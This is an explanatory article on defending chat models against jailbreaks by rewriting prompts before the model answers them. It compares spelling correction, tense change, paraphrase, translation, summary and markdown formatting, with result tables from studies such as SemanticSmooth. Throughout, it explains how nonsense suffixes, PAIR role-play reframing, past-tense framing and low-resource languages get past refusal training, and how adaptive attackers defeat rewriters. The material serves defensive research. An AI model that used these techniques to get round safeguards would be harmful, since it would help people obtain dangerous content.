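# Rewriting adversarial prompts by spelling correction, paraphrase, translation and summary before a model answers

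## What does it mean to rewrite a prompt before answering it, and which attacks is this meant to undo?

Companies that offer chatbots train their language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or malware. A jailbreak is a prompt edited so that the model answers a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Prompt rewriting is one defence against jailbreaks. A program or language model called the rewriter alters the user's prompt, for instance by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing the text. The protected model, called the target model, then receives only the altered text and answers it. The defence does not change the target model, so an operator can use it with a model that somebody else trained.

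Researchers in image recognition had already used a generative model to encode and redraw doctored pictures before classifying them. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tried the equivalent for text by having one language model paraphrase prompts for another. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, compared seven ways of altering prompts in a system called SemanticSmooth.

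### Why an edited request gets an answer

A harmful request is still harmful when it is misspelled or made by a character in a story. A model that refuses the plain version but answers the edited one has reacted to how the request is written, which is why *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking as a failure of invariance.

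*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes to explain why jailbreaks work, mismatched generalization and competing objectives. Mismatched generalization arises because models learn to read from an enormous range of text, including typos, foreign languages and codes, while safety training uses far fewer examples and probably few strange ones. A model can therefore understand an odd prompt without having learned to refuse it. Competing objectives arise because developers also train models to be helpful and to follow instructions, and a prompt can appeal to those habits strongly enough to outweigh the habit of refusing. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the same two causes.

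More recent work has looked for the failure inside the models. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then put both into role-play scenarios. When the scenario overcame a refusal, the internal difference between the two requests was still strong at the words of the request but had faded by the point where the answer begins. Reversing some of the internal changes restored refusals, so those changes help cause the failure. *HARC* (2026) found that one role-play prompt suppressed the model's refusal signal but not its harm signal, while an attack that disguises the request as computer code suppressed both.

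If these measurements hold more widely, the rewriting needed depends on the attack. Removing a story from around the request may be enough when the model already detects the harm. If the disguise keeps the model from detecting it, the rewriter first has to reword the request so that the model can.

### Four kinds of edit

The crudest edits alter characters through misspellings, lookalike letters, digits in place of letters, or invisible symbols. Language models read text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, so a small edit can completely change the tokens. In an example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), "young" is a single token, while the typo "youneg" splits into "you" and "neg". Chat models still handle such fragments well. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) traced this ability to the stage of training in which developers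 fine-tune a model on example conversations; models without that stage produced incoherent text. However, altering characters does not reliably get past a refusal. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, tested five small open models and found that the effect of light, readable alterations depended on the model. Heavy alterations cut the share of harmful answers from about 23% to under 3%, and in most cases where a harmful answer disappeared, the model had misunderstood the request.

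A nonsense suffix is a string of odd tokens that a search program has optimised and attached to a harmful request. Such suffixes suppress the internal direction that governs refusal, according to research by Arditi and colleagues that Chowdhury and colleagues build on. They are also conspicuous. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites a measurement in which nearly 90% of them had a perplexity above 1,000, where perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. Their effect depends on particular tokens in a particular order, so a rewriter that doesn't copy the string exactly may break the attack.

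Reframing attacks put the harmful request in fluent prose, such as a story, a role or a persuasive argument. Pratap and colleagues call these semantic attacks and define them as text that is about as predictable as ordinary writing and contains no short stretch whose removal would neutralise the attack. A spelling corrector has nothing to correct in such a prompt. Researchers disagree about which attacks belong in this group. PAIR, an automatic attack, uses a second language model to write and revise prompts against the target. Ji and colleagues count it among the readable, prompt-level attacks, whereas Pratap and colleagues group it with nonsense suffixes and reserve "semantic" for material such as role-play prompts that circulate in public. Two papers may therefore both report that a defence works on semantic attacks without having tested it on the same ones.

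The remaining kind of attack changes the prompt's language. Safety training in English may carry over poorly to languages that make up little of the training text, which is another case of mismatched generalization. Defenders also use translation, which is one of the seven operations in SemanticSmooth. Ji and colleagues translate into French because all the models they tested were trained on plenty of it.

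### From prompt to answer

A user in a hurry types a harmless request: "Plese wriet a four-line peom about autunm and end it with the word rain." A rewriting defence processes it in these steps.

1. The system inserts the user's text into an instruction for the rewriter. For spelling correction in SemanticSmooth, the instruction tells the rewriter to find the errors, rewrite the faulty parts and keep every correct sentence.
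2. The rewriter returns "Please write a four-line poem about autumn and end it with the word rain." Ji and colleagues ask for this text in a labelled field, so that a program can extract it.
3. The target model receives the corrected request as if the user had typed it, and writes the poem.

If the same misspellings had disguised a harmful request, step 2 would have produced the plain version, which the target model has been trained to refuse. Correcting errors is also useful when there is no attacker. *Robustness of Prompting* (2025) uses an error-correction step to restore garbled but harmless questions before a model answers them.

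The rewriter can be a separate model, as when Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase prompts for much smaller target models. It can also be the target model working under a different instruction, as in SemanticSmooth, which saves the operator from running a second system. The rewriter is normally a language model, so it may follow instructions in the user's text instead of rewriting it. GPT-3.5 occasionally answered a prompt instead of paraphrasing it, and the target then received that answer as its input. For one of their models, Llama-2, Ji and colleagues added an explicit instruction to ignore any requests in the text. A rewriter may also refuse to rewrite a harmful prompt. Jain and colleagues count this as a possible second benefit, because the attack must then get past two models.

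SemanticSmooth runs steps 1 to 3 on ten copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote on whether to answer. Its seven rewriting operations fall into three levels. The right-hand column below shows how each could rewrite the autumn request.

| Level | Rewriting operation | What the rewriter does | The request afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Spelling correction | Corrects typing and grammar errors | Please write a four-line poem about autumn and end it with the word rain. |
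| Word | Past tense | Puts all verbs in the past tense | Plese wrote a four-line peom about autunm and ended it with the word rain. |
| Word | Synonyms | Replaces nouns and verbs with similar words | Plese compose a four-line verse about fall and finish it with the term rain. |
| Prompt | Translation | Puts the text into French; the answer still comes in English | Écris un poème de quatre vers sur l'automne et termine-le par le mot pluie. |
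| Prompt | Summary | Shortens the text | Four-line autumn poem ending in "rain". |
| Prompt | Paraphrase | Says the same in other words | I would like a poem on autumn, four lines long, with "rain" as its final word. |
| Structure | Markdown formatting | Sorts the text under headings | Task: write a poem about autumn. Requirement: four lines. Constraint: end with "rain". |

Rewriting a prompt before answering it has no settled name. Papers call it "paraphrase defence", "semantic transformations", purifying a prompt, "paraphrase-based sanitization" (*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026)) or "input-transformation defenses" (*AlcaTRAz* (2026)). Some labels also cover other defences. "Input modification" in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) includes safety instructions that the operator adds to an otherwise unchanged prompt, and "prompt pre-processing"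 in *MT-JailBench* (2026) includes blocking a prompt outright, so a result reported under either label may not involve rewriting.

### Changing enough and not too much

A rewriting defence has to meet two conditions. The target model should refuse a jailbreak after it has been rewritten, and should answer a rewritten ordinary request as well as it would answer the original. Deleting the whole prompt would meet the first condition but fail the second, while leaving the prompt unchanged would do the opposite. A useful rewriter has to change the prompt enough to disrupt an attack while preserving the meaning of an ordinary request, usually without information about which kind of prompt it has received.

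Ji and colleagues describe the trade-off with their own operations. Correcting spelling barely changes a well-spelled prompt, whether it is an ordinary request or a reframing attack. A summary can remove the fictional setting from an attack, but it can also remove a user's conditions. If it shortened the autumn request to "write an autumn poem", the target model would produce something pleasant that the user did not ask for. This difference in meaning between the original and rewritten prompts is called semantic drift. Even spelling correction, the mildest operation, can cause it. If a teacher pasted in a pupil's sentence and asked how many words were misspelled, the model would answer "none" because the errors would already have been corrected.

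Even a perfect rewrite, which turns a jailbreak back into the plain request, helps only if the target model refuses that request, and some models do not. In Maddula's tests, Mistral 7B gave harmful answers to 91% of the requests when they were worded plainly.

### How researchers measure the defence

The main number is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = (harmful requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer) ÷ (harmful requests tried)

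When there are hundreds or thousands of answers to check, another language model, called the judge, usually decides which ones count as harmful. Ji and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate each answer from 1, for a refusal, to 10, for a full violation of ethical, legal or safety guidelines. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) used a classifier that receives the specific harmful behaviour and decides whether the answer is an instance of it. Success rates from papers that use different judges are therefore hard to compare.

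A low attack success rate can also mislead. Maddula sorted answers into four classes instead of two, including one for answers that misunderstood the question. The five models had given 343 harmful answers to plain requests. When the same requests were encoded, 299 of those answers became misunderstandings and only 34 became refusals or other safe replies. The judge in that study may have overcounted misunderstandings somewhat, but the gap is wide. A measure that counted only compliance and refusal would have shown a large gain in safety. A rewriter that garbles prompts could similarly lower the attack success rate while also making the model's answers to other prompts worse.

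The rate depends just as much on what the attacker has prepared for. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the jailbreak against the undefended model and then tries it on the defended one. In an adaptive attack, the attacker prepares it against the defended model. Bayoumi and colleagues compared a fixed test with an adaptive one. Their strongest defence, which adds protective instructions to the prompt and then checks the answer, let through 9.7% of a fixed set of prompts on Qwen2.5-7B. An attacker who had ten attempts and could revise after each failure succeeded on 45.0%.

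The harmful requests come mostly from two collections, AdvBench and JailbreakBench. AdvBench contains many near-duplicates, so Ji and colleagues took 50 distinct requests from it and added 100 from JailbreakBench. With 150 requests, each one changes the attack success rate by two thirds of a percentage point, so differences of one or two points mean little. Both collections consist of plain requests that researchers turn into jailbreaks. The plain versions now draw too few harmful answers to show which defences work better. Bayoumi and colleagues got harmful answers to 0.7% and 2.2% of them from undefended models and switched to a harder set.

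Utility is how well the defended model answers ordinary, harmless prompts, and SemanticSmooth's evaluation measures it with four test sets. AlpacaEval is a collection of 805 general instructions, of which Ji and colleagues used 200. GPT-4 compares the model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, and the score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. InstFollow, better known as IFEval, has 541 instructions with conditions that a program can check, such as a required closing phrase. Of the four, it tests most directly whether a rewrite has dropped part of a request like the one for the autumn poem. OpenBookQA asks questions that need common knowledge and several steps of reasoning, and PiQA asks about everyday physical situations. The study used 500 questions from each and scored the answers by accuracy.

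## What can correcting spelling, changing the tense or swapping synonyms undo?

Researchers first repaired doctored text to protect classifiers, programs that sort text under labels such as "spam" and "not spam". Spammers had long misspelled words to get past e-mail filters while keeping their messages readable, and a filter that could restore the words would catch those messages again. When applied to a prompt before a chat model reads it, word-level repairs break most nonsense suffixes but are much less effective against attacks written in fluent prose.

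### A word recogniser in front of a classifier

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, measured how much small misspellings reduce a classifier's accuracy. For their main test, they trained BERT, a language model from Google, to label film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker could swap two neighbouring letters, drop a letter, add one, or replace one with its neighbour on the keyboard. To keep the text readable, the attacker could not change short words or the first or last letter of any word. Human readers still recognised the original opinion in 48 of 50 reviews that had fooled a classifier. BERT's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 45.8% when the attacker chose one edit per sentence, and to 24.6% with two.

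One edit lowered BERT's accuracy by more than 44 points, while a simpler classifier with a fixed list of whole words lost about 21. The difference comes from how they tokenize misspellings. The simpler classifier turns nearly every misspelling of "beautiful" into the same unknown-word token. BERT splits an unfamiliar word into pieces, and each misspelling gives different pieces, so an attacker has many more inputs to try.

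Pruthi and colleagues placed a word recogniser in front of the classifier. This small neural network receives each word's first letter, its last letter, and the letters between them in no particular order. It processes the whole sentence and predicts the intended word at each position from a vocabulary of 10,000. The researchers trained it by corrupting film reviews and having it recover the originals, so they needed no labels and did not have to change the classifier. Since the network ignores the order of the inner letters, "beautiful" and "beuatiful" are identical to it. With the most protective version of the recogniser, BERT scored 88.3% with or without letter swaps.

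The network also needs a rule for words outside its vocabulary. The researchers compared three, with these results when the attacker could use all four kinds of edit:

| Rule for an unknown word | Words recognised wrongly | Distinct outputs per 100 misspelled versions | BERT's accuracy, one edit | BERT's accuracy, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it as it is | 10.2% | 30.3 | 68.0% | 58.5% |
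| Pass it to a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary | 6.9% | 14.7 | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Replace it with "a" | 10.6% | 11.3 | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The most accurate recogniser did not give the most protection. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity, which the third column reports:

sensitivity = (distinct inputs that reach the classifier) ÷ (misspelled versions of the sentence), averaged over sentences

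Replacing an unknown word with "a" discards information but leaves the attacker fewer outcomes to choose from. It also means the recogniser sometimes overwrites correctly spelled names. Both alternatives in the study did worse. An off-the-shelf spelling checker restored BERT's accuracy to 67.0% after one edit, and training BERT on attacked examples raised it to only 47.0%.

A language model used as a spelling corrector has no closed vocabulary, and SemanticSmooth samples its rewrites, so the same prompt can come out differently each time. Such a corrector would probably score badly on sensitivity, but the randomness makes it harder for an attacker to know which version the target model will receive.

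### Repair by language models

Later systems rewrite the whole text instead of choosing a replacement for each word, so they can handle missing, extra or wrong words as well as wrong letters.

Feng, Gu and colleagues, in *Learning from Mistakes*, presented such a corrector, LIMIT, at the AAAI conference in 2025. They corrupted 300,000 texts and trained a text-to-text model to restore them. During training the model also produces several corrections of its own, and a ranking by closeness to the right answer teaches it to prefer the better ones. A second device works against over-correction, which means changing text that was already right. When LIMIT chooses its output, it scores each candidate as follows:

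score = sum over the tokens of [log-probability of the token + α × similarity of the token to the input text]

The number α sets how strongly the output must stay close to the input; 0.5 worked best. On Chinese text with mixed kinds of error, LIMIT over-corrected 33 samples, compared with 124 for ordinary fine-tuning, and it also missed far fewer real errors. When used to defend BERT against 14 attack methods on English tasks, LIMIT raised accuracy from 32.3% to 66.2% on sentiment and from 37.0% to 84.0% on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The gains on attacked Chinese tasks were much smaller, at most about three and a half points. Staying close to the input suits typo repair, but it would presumably also preserve a story wrapped around a harmful request.

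In *Text Laundering*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase every text, without special training, before it reached the classifier. In their best result, a character-level attack had cut a classifier's accuracy on film reviews to 16.97%, and paraphrasing raised it to 93.85%, almost the level on clean text. An attack that replaces whole words with similar ones had cut the same classifier's accuracy to 4.70%, and paraphrasing raised it only to 72.59%. For both classifiers and all three datasets in the study, accuracy after paraphrasing was higher for character edits than for word replacements. A plausible reason is that a misspelled word still resembles the original, while a correctly spelled replacement gives little indication of the original word.

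For operators who cannot send users' text to an outside company, Jiang and colleagues also trained GPT-2, a much smaller model, on ChatGPT's paraphrases. The trained GPT-2 restored 62.44% in the character-level case and 59.29% in the word-level case. ATINTER, an earlier rewriter trained for a particular dataset, restored 38.27% and 20.36%.

Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Text Purification*, reported a similar success with GPT-3.5. Word replacements had lowered BERT's accuracy on news topics to 19.4%, and the rewritten texts raised it to 81.3%. However, the instruction to GPT-3.5 included the correct topic, which a real defence does not know, and asked for a sentence that the classifier would place under it. Accuracy was 78% without the request to aim for the correct label, and 52.7% with a plain instruction to paraphrase that contained no labels. The last figure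 is the fairest guide to what an operator could expect from this set-up. Jiang and colleagues started from almost the same accuracy (19.86%) on the same news dataset, with the same attack and the same kind of classifier. They reached 83.25% by paraphrasing without labels, using an instruction they had found by trial and error. The wording of the instruction may therefore matter a great deal, although the two studies could also differ in the strength of the attack or the version of the model.

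Examples from Moraffah and colleagues show why success with classifiers may not carry over to chat. In one, the rewritten news item still contains the attack's strange replacement for "fraud squad", but the classifier gets the topic right anyway. In another, the original report said that consumer prices fell because a rise in energy costs had reversed, but the rewritten version says they fell because energy costs increased. The topic is still business, so the classifier is correct, but a chat model asked to explain the news would start from a false statement.

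The studies also measured accuracy under different kinds of attack. Pruthi and colleagues' 75.0% is a worst case, in which the attacker looks for an edit that defeats the classifier and the recogniser together. Both Jiang and colleagues and Moraffah and colleagues prepared their attacks against the classifier alone and rewrote the attacked texts afterwards, so their higher figures are for transfer attacks.

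### Typos in current chat models

Small changes to the text can cause errors in newer models as well as in classifiers from 2019. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one letter in a tenth of the words in harmless test questions. When the changes imitated keyboard slips, GPT-5.4's average accuracy on four reasoning tests fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. With extended reasoning on, it fell from 90.5% to 75.8%. Filler words such as "um" made almost no difference to the open models in the study, even though they also lengthen the prompt.

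To find out why, Zhu and colleagues examined the internals of four open models. The models gave disproportionate attention to the fragments of broken words, where attention is the weighting that sets how much each token affects the processing of the others. Reducing this attention alone made accuracy worse, because the models also use the fragments to reconstruct the intended word. Restoring both the original tokens and attention recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three of the four models.

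Spelling checkers did not reliably repair the garbled text, and neither did asking a model to fix it first. A check on the tokens could detect a broken word but not recover it. Numbers caused most of the failures in arithmetic problems, and the rest of a problem doesn't reveal what a mistyped number should have been. Recognising a harmful request probably takes less precision than arithmetic, since several words usually point to the same subject. Still, a spelling corrector cannot be counted on to restore every garbled request.

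Maddula's tests on small open models showed that misspelling alone is an unreliable way to get past a chat model's refusals, so spelling correction may not often be needed. The harder task for word-level rewriting is to undo attacks that do work on chat models.

### Three operations against suffixes and stories

Ji and colleagues tested spelling correction, past tense and synonym replacement one at a time on three chat models, Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2. Each test kept the ten copies and the majority vote. The transfer attacks were nonsense suffixes from a search program called GCG and reframing attacks from PAIR. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

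| Target model | Attack | No defence | Spelling correction | Past tense | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Nonsense suffix | 97.3 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 12.0 |
| Vicuna | PAIR | 93.7 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Nonsense suffix | 53.3 | 13.7 | 20.3 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | PAIR | 76.0 | 34.0 | 27.3 | 31.3 |
| Llama-2 | Nonsense suffix | 91.3 | 1.3 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| Llama-2 | PAIR | 83.3 | 61.3 | 56.7 | 53.3 |

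On Vicuna and Llama-2, the operations stopped most of the suffix attacks that had worked, but more than half of the PAIR attacks still worked. The difference was smaller on GPT-3.5, partly because suffixes worked on it only about half the time to begin with.

Ji and colleagues' explanation for the contrast is that a suffix consists largely of errors to correct, whereas PAIR's fluent prompts rarely contain a misspelling.

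This explanation suits spelling correction better than it suits the past tense. A suffix contains few recognisable verbs, and Ji and colleagues expected a change of tense to do less against it. It was indeed the weakest of the three operations against suffixes on every model, yet it still stopped most of them. In the example they print, the rewriter did much more than change verbs: it dropped words, altered capital letters and respaced the punctuation. Retyping the string inexactly was probably enough to break the attack. (What the suffix becomes once the rewriter has retyped it is a separate matter.)

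Tests with random character changes also suggest that, against a suffix, changing the text matters more than repairing it. Ji and colleagues ran SmoothLLM, an earlier defence that swaps characters at random in ten copies of the prompt. It cut the success of suffixes on Vicuna to 2.7%, lower than any of the three word-level operations did. Spelling correction did far less damage to ordinary instructions, which is the main reason to prefer it.

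The word-replacement attack on classifiers tries many similar words and keeps the ones that mislead the classifier. The rewriter in SemanticSmooth also replaces words with synonyms, but it doesn't choose them to mislead a model. If a jailbreak depends on carefully selected wording, replacing words this way is likely to make it fail.

It is less clear why spelling correction helped against PAIR. The success rate on Vicuna fell by 37 points, although the prompts contained almost nothing to correct. The vote may explain part of the fall, because a chat model's answers vary between attempts and a jailbreak that worked once may fail on most of ten tries. The rewriter may also have made changes beyond spelling, or refused to process some prompts. Ji and colleagues report no test that took a majority vote over the target model's answers to ten unaltered copies of each prompt, so there is no way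 to tell how much of the improvement came from correcting the spelling.

The operations differ a little more in their effect on hand-written jailbreaks. Ji and colleagues tested two collections, which succeeded against undefended Vicuna 36.7% and 42.7% of the time. Spelling correction lowered each rate by only four points, while changing the tense to past or swapping synonyms lowered them to between 19.3% and 24.7%. Every operation used the same vote, so the change of wording must have helped here, even though the role or story around the request presumably remained.

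All the results above come from attackers who had not prepared for a rewriter. When PAIR could revise its prompts against the defended Vicuna, it succeeded on 61.3% of requests with spelling correction, 64.0% with past tense and 56.7% with synonyms, compared with 74.7% in the same test without a defence. There are no adaptive figures for suffixes. GCG chooses which tokens to change by calculating gradients back through the model, which it cannot do through a rewriter that outputs ordinary text. The large reductions for suffixes therefore apply only to suffixes prepared against the undefended model.

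### Past, present or future

SemanticSmooth puts all verbs in the past tense, which may make models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that refusal training generalises poorly to harmful requests about the past and somewhat better, though still imperfectly, to those about the future. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested newer models, putting 60 harmful requests to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus in English and Hausa. The share of safe answers was 40.0% in the present tense, 15.6% in the past and 57.2% in the future.

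A rewriter that moves every prompt into the past tense could thus make a harmful request more likely to get an answer. The SemanticSmooth results show no sign of this. Past tense defended against PAIR slightly better than spelling correction did on all three models. But the test was not designed to find the problem, since all five attack sets consist of jailbreaks, many of which already worked. The danger would be greatest for plain harmful requests that the target model would refuse as originally worded, and the study reports no results for those.

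The rewriting operation also differs from those in the other two studies. Putting the verb in "Write a poem" into the past tense gives "Wrote a poem", a fragment that is neither a request nor a question. Said and Sani's past-tense prompts are questions about how people did something, with a phrase that sets the time. Their result reflects this whole historical framing, and changing only the verb endings may have a much weaker effect.

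If an operator wants to standardise tense, the present looks like the better choice. Refusal training probably covers direct requests in the present tense most thoroughly, and rewriting prompts into that form would undo historical framing. Said and Sani's results would support using the future tense instead, but in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, requests about the future drew more harmful answers than direct ones. The studies used different models and allowed different numbers of attempts, so the disagreement is hard to resolve.

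No published defence seems to have tried rewriting prompts into the present or future tense. A useful comparison would rewrite the same harmful requests, some plain and some disguised, into the past, present and future, and give the target model a single copy of each rewrite, with no vote over several copies. A present-tense rewriter would have to remove dates and phrases such as "years ago" as well as past-tense verbs, since a question can still be about the past without those verbs. But this would distort genuine history questions. For example, "How did people keep food cold in 1850?" would become a question about refrigerators.

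## What can paraphrasing, translating or summarising undo?

Word-level repairs leave the sentences around a harmful request in place, so they mostly fail to remove a story or role. Paraphrase, translation, summary and markdown formatting rework the whole prompt, and all four break most nonsense suffixes. Summary works best against reframing attacks, probably because it can shorten the story and make the request easier to recognise.

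### A single paraphrase

In the paraphrase defence that Jain and colleagues tested in 2023, GPT-3.5 rewrites the user's prompt once, and the target model answers the rewritten version. GPT-3.5 receives the prompt after the instruction "paraphrase the following sentences:" and returns at most 100 tokens. The researchers set its temperature, which controls how much a model's wording varies, to 0.7.

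The attack was a nonsense suffix of 20 tokens, found in 500 search steps against two small open chat models, Vicuna and Guanaco. The researchers also tried it on a third model, Alpaca. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Target model | Plain request | Request with suffix | Request with suffix, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5 | 79 | 5 |
| Guanaco-7B | 31 | 96 | 33 |
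| Alpaca-7B | 95 | 96 | 88 |

Paraphrasing lowered attack success rates on Vicuna and Guanaco almost exactly to those for plain requests. In Jain and colleagues' printed examples, GPT-3.5 left out the suffix and reworded the request, which remained as obviously harmful. On Vicuna, paraphrasing did not cause any previously unsuccessful attack to succeed.

Alpaca gave harmful answers to 95% of the plain requests, so removing the suffix could not help much. The small drop to 88% occurred because GPT-3.5, the rewriter, recognised some requests as harmful and did not paraphrase them.

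An attacker with full access to the rewriter may be able to make it reproduce an adversarial suffix. Jain and colleagues found an input that made Llama-2, acting as the rewriter, return all ten tokens of a chosen string. They expected this to be much harder if the rewriter's parameters and instructions were secret.

Jain and colleagues also tested a milder change called retokenisation, which keeps the words the same but splits their tokens. A tokeniser builds tokens by merging smaller pieces, so skipping some merges at random produces more and shorter tokens. "Studying" may become "study" and "ing". The best setting skipped 40% of the merges. It lowered the success rate of the adversarial suffix from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but did not help on a third model, Falcon. It also made Vicuna slightly more likely to answer harmful requests that had no suffix (11% instead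 of 6%). Jain and colleagues suspect that models learn to refuse harmful requests made of normal tokens, and refuse less reliably when those tokens are broken up.

Retokenisation also changes the suffix's tokens, yet about half the attacks on Vicuna and Guanaco still worked. A small change to the suffix is therefore not always enough to stop an attack, and much of the benefit of paraphrasing probably comes from replacing or dropping the suffix entirely.

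### Four operations compared

Ji and colleagues tested paraphrase, translation, summary and markdown formatting separately in SemanticSmooth. They used the same set-up as for the word-level operations, including the ten copies and the vote. The table gives the success rates of transfer attacks in per cent.

| Target model | Attack | No defence | Paraphrase | Translation | Summary | Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
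| Vicuna | Nonsense suffix | 97.3 | 15.3 | 10.7 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| Vicuna | PAIR | 93.7 | 44.0 | 49.3 | 26.7 | 31.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Nonsense suffix | 53.3 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | PAIR | 76.0 | 38.7 | 37.3 | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| Llama-2 | Nonsense suffix | 91.3 | 2.0 | 7.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| Llama-2 | PAIR | 83.3 | 49.3 | 63.3 | 29.3 | 36.7 |

Against suffixes, the choice of operation makes little difference. Against PAIR's fluent prompts, summarising gave the lowest attack success rate on every model, with markdown formatting close behind. Translation did no better than spelling correction on Llama-2. On Vicuna, the operations ranked in the same order under a second scoring method, which rates answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a successful jailbreak.

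The order was the same when PAIR could revise its prompts against the defended Vicuna, except that paraphrase and translation swapped places. Paraphrasing gave little protection, reducing PAIR's success rate from 74.7% without a defence to 67.3%. The rate was 63.3% with translation, 47.3% with markdown and still 41.3% with summary, the most effective operation.

Ji and colleagues also ran the single GPT-3.5 paraphrase on the same attacks. It left 22.7% of suffixes working on their Vicuna, which was larger and newer than the one on which Jain and colleagues measured 5%. The two studies used different requests, suffixes and models, so the 5% figure does not show that paraphrasing removes the attack in general. Against PAIR, the single paraphrase left success rates of 42.0% on Vicuna, 42.7% on GPT-3.5 and 32.7% on Llama-2. The attack succeeded more often on Llama-2, at 49.3%, when the defence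 used ten paraphrases written by Llama-2 itself. Ji and colleagues note that Llama-2 had trouble following the rewriting instructions, so an operator with a weak target model may do better with a separate rewriter.

### Why a summary does more than a paraphrase

A harmless request in a fictional frame shows how the operations differ: "You are an old lighthouse keeper in a novel. A young sailor asks you how to tie a bowline. Tell him in your own words."

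| Rewriting operation | The request afterwards |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Imagine that you are an elderly lighthouse keeper in a work of fiction. A sailor, still young, wants to learn the bowline. Explain it to him as you would put it. |
| Translation | Tu es un vieux gardien de phare dans un roman. Un jeune marin te demande comment faire un nœud de chaise. Explique-le-lui avec tes propres mots. |
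| Summary | Explain how to tie a bowline, as a lighthouse keeper would. |
| Markdown | Setting: a novel. Role: an old lighthouse keeper. Task: explain to a young sailor how to tie a bowline. |

An accurate paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original, so if a jailbreak works because of its story, the paraphrase retells that story in new words. Paraphrasing may still help when an attack depends on particular phrases, which would explain why it halved PAIR's success on Vicuna. For one collection of hand-written jailbreaks, paraphrasing cut the success rate on Vicuna only from 36.7% to 33.3%, while summarising cut it to 10.7%. Pratap and colleagues tested a wider set of reframing attacks on newer models and found that the average success rate was slightly higher with meaning-preserving rewrites than with no defence.

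When summarising a prompt, the rewriter usually keeps the task and shortens the background, so the request makes up more of what the target model reads. Ji and colleagues attribute the result to this loss of fictional context.

The study's example only partly supports the explanation. The summary of a PAIR prompt was two sentences shorter than the original and left out the premise that crime was legal in the story's world, but it kept the fictional character, the plot, and a demand that the answer begin by agreeing. The summary weakened the fictional frame without removing it, and the study does not measure how often summaries removed the frame completely.

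The markdown results suggest that brevity is not essential. Formatting keeps the role and the setting, as the lighthouse example shows, but puts the task under its own heading. If the target model recognises a request more easily when it is separated from its background, summarising and formatting should both work well, and they did. Or they may work simply because they change the prompt more than the other operations do. Ji and colleagues describe markdown formatting as the most drastic of their seven operations.

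A less welcome explanation is that a summary loses details the harmful answer needed, just as it loses details of ordinary requests. The attack would then fail because the model gave a vague or irrelevant answer. Recording whether each summary removed the frame, whether it kept the request intact and whether the model refused could separate these explanations.

### Translation and the language of refusal

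SemanticSmooth translates prompts into French, so whether the target model refuses depends on how well its refusal training carries over to French. Translation can disrupt the wording of an attack but also put the request into a language in which the model refuses less often.

According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Yong, Menghini and Bach showed in 2023 that harmful requests got past a widely used model's safeguards far more often in languages with little training text than in languages with more. Deng and colleagues (2024) found that prompts in such languages were about three times as likely to draw harmful content as prompts in well-covered languages, even when users did not intend to attack the model.

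One explanation comes from earlier research by Wang and colleagues on the internals of models, as described in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026). The internal direction that governs refusal worked in every language they tried, but the models often separated harmful from harmless prompts poorly outside English. A model can therefore be capable of refusing in a language and still fail to detect that a request in it is harmful.

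The effect of changing the language also depends on the model. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) tested two small open models on the same prompts in English and 11 other languages. Outside English, Llama-3.1-8B refused too few harmful requests, while Qwen2.5-7B refused too many harmless ones in all 11 languages. Language hardly affects refusals in some newer models. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) varied the languages of different parts of the prompt, and GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of the time across nine configurations.

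The gap should be small for a language as well covered as French, but weaker refusal in French may be one reason translation did so little against PAIR on Llama-2. Poor translations by Llama-2 could also explain this. The success rate for plain harmful requests in French would help decide between the two explanations, but the study does not report it.

These findings favour a rewriter that outputs English when the target model's refusal training is mostly in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that translation and additional processing in English helped smaller models and languages with little training text, but brought little benefit to Llama models with 70 billion parameters.

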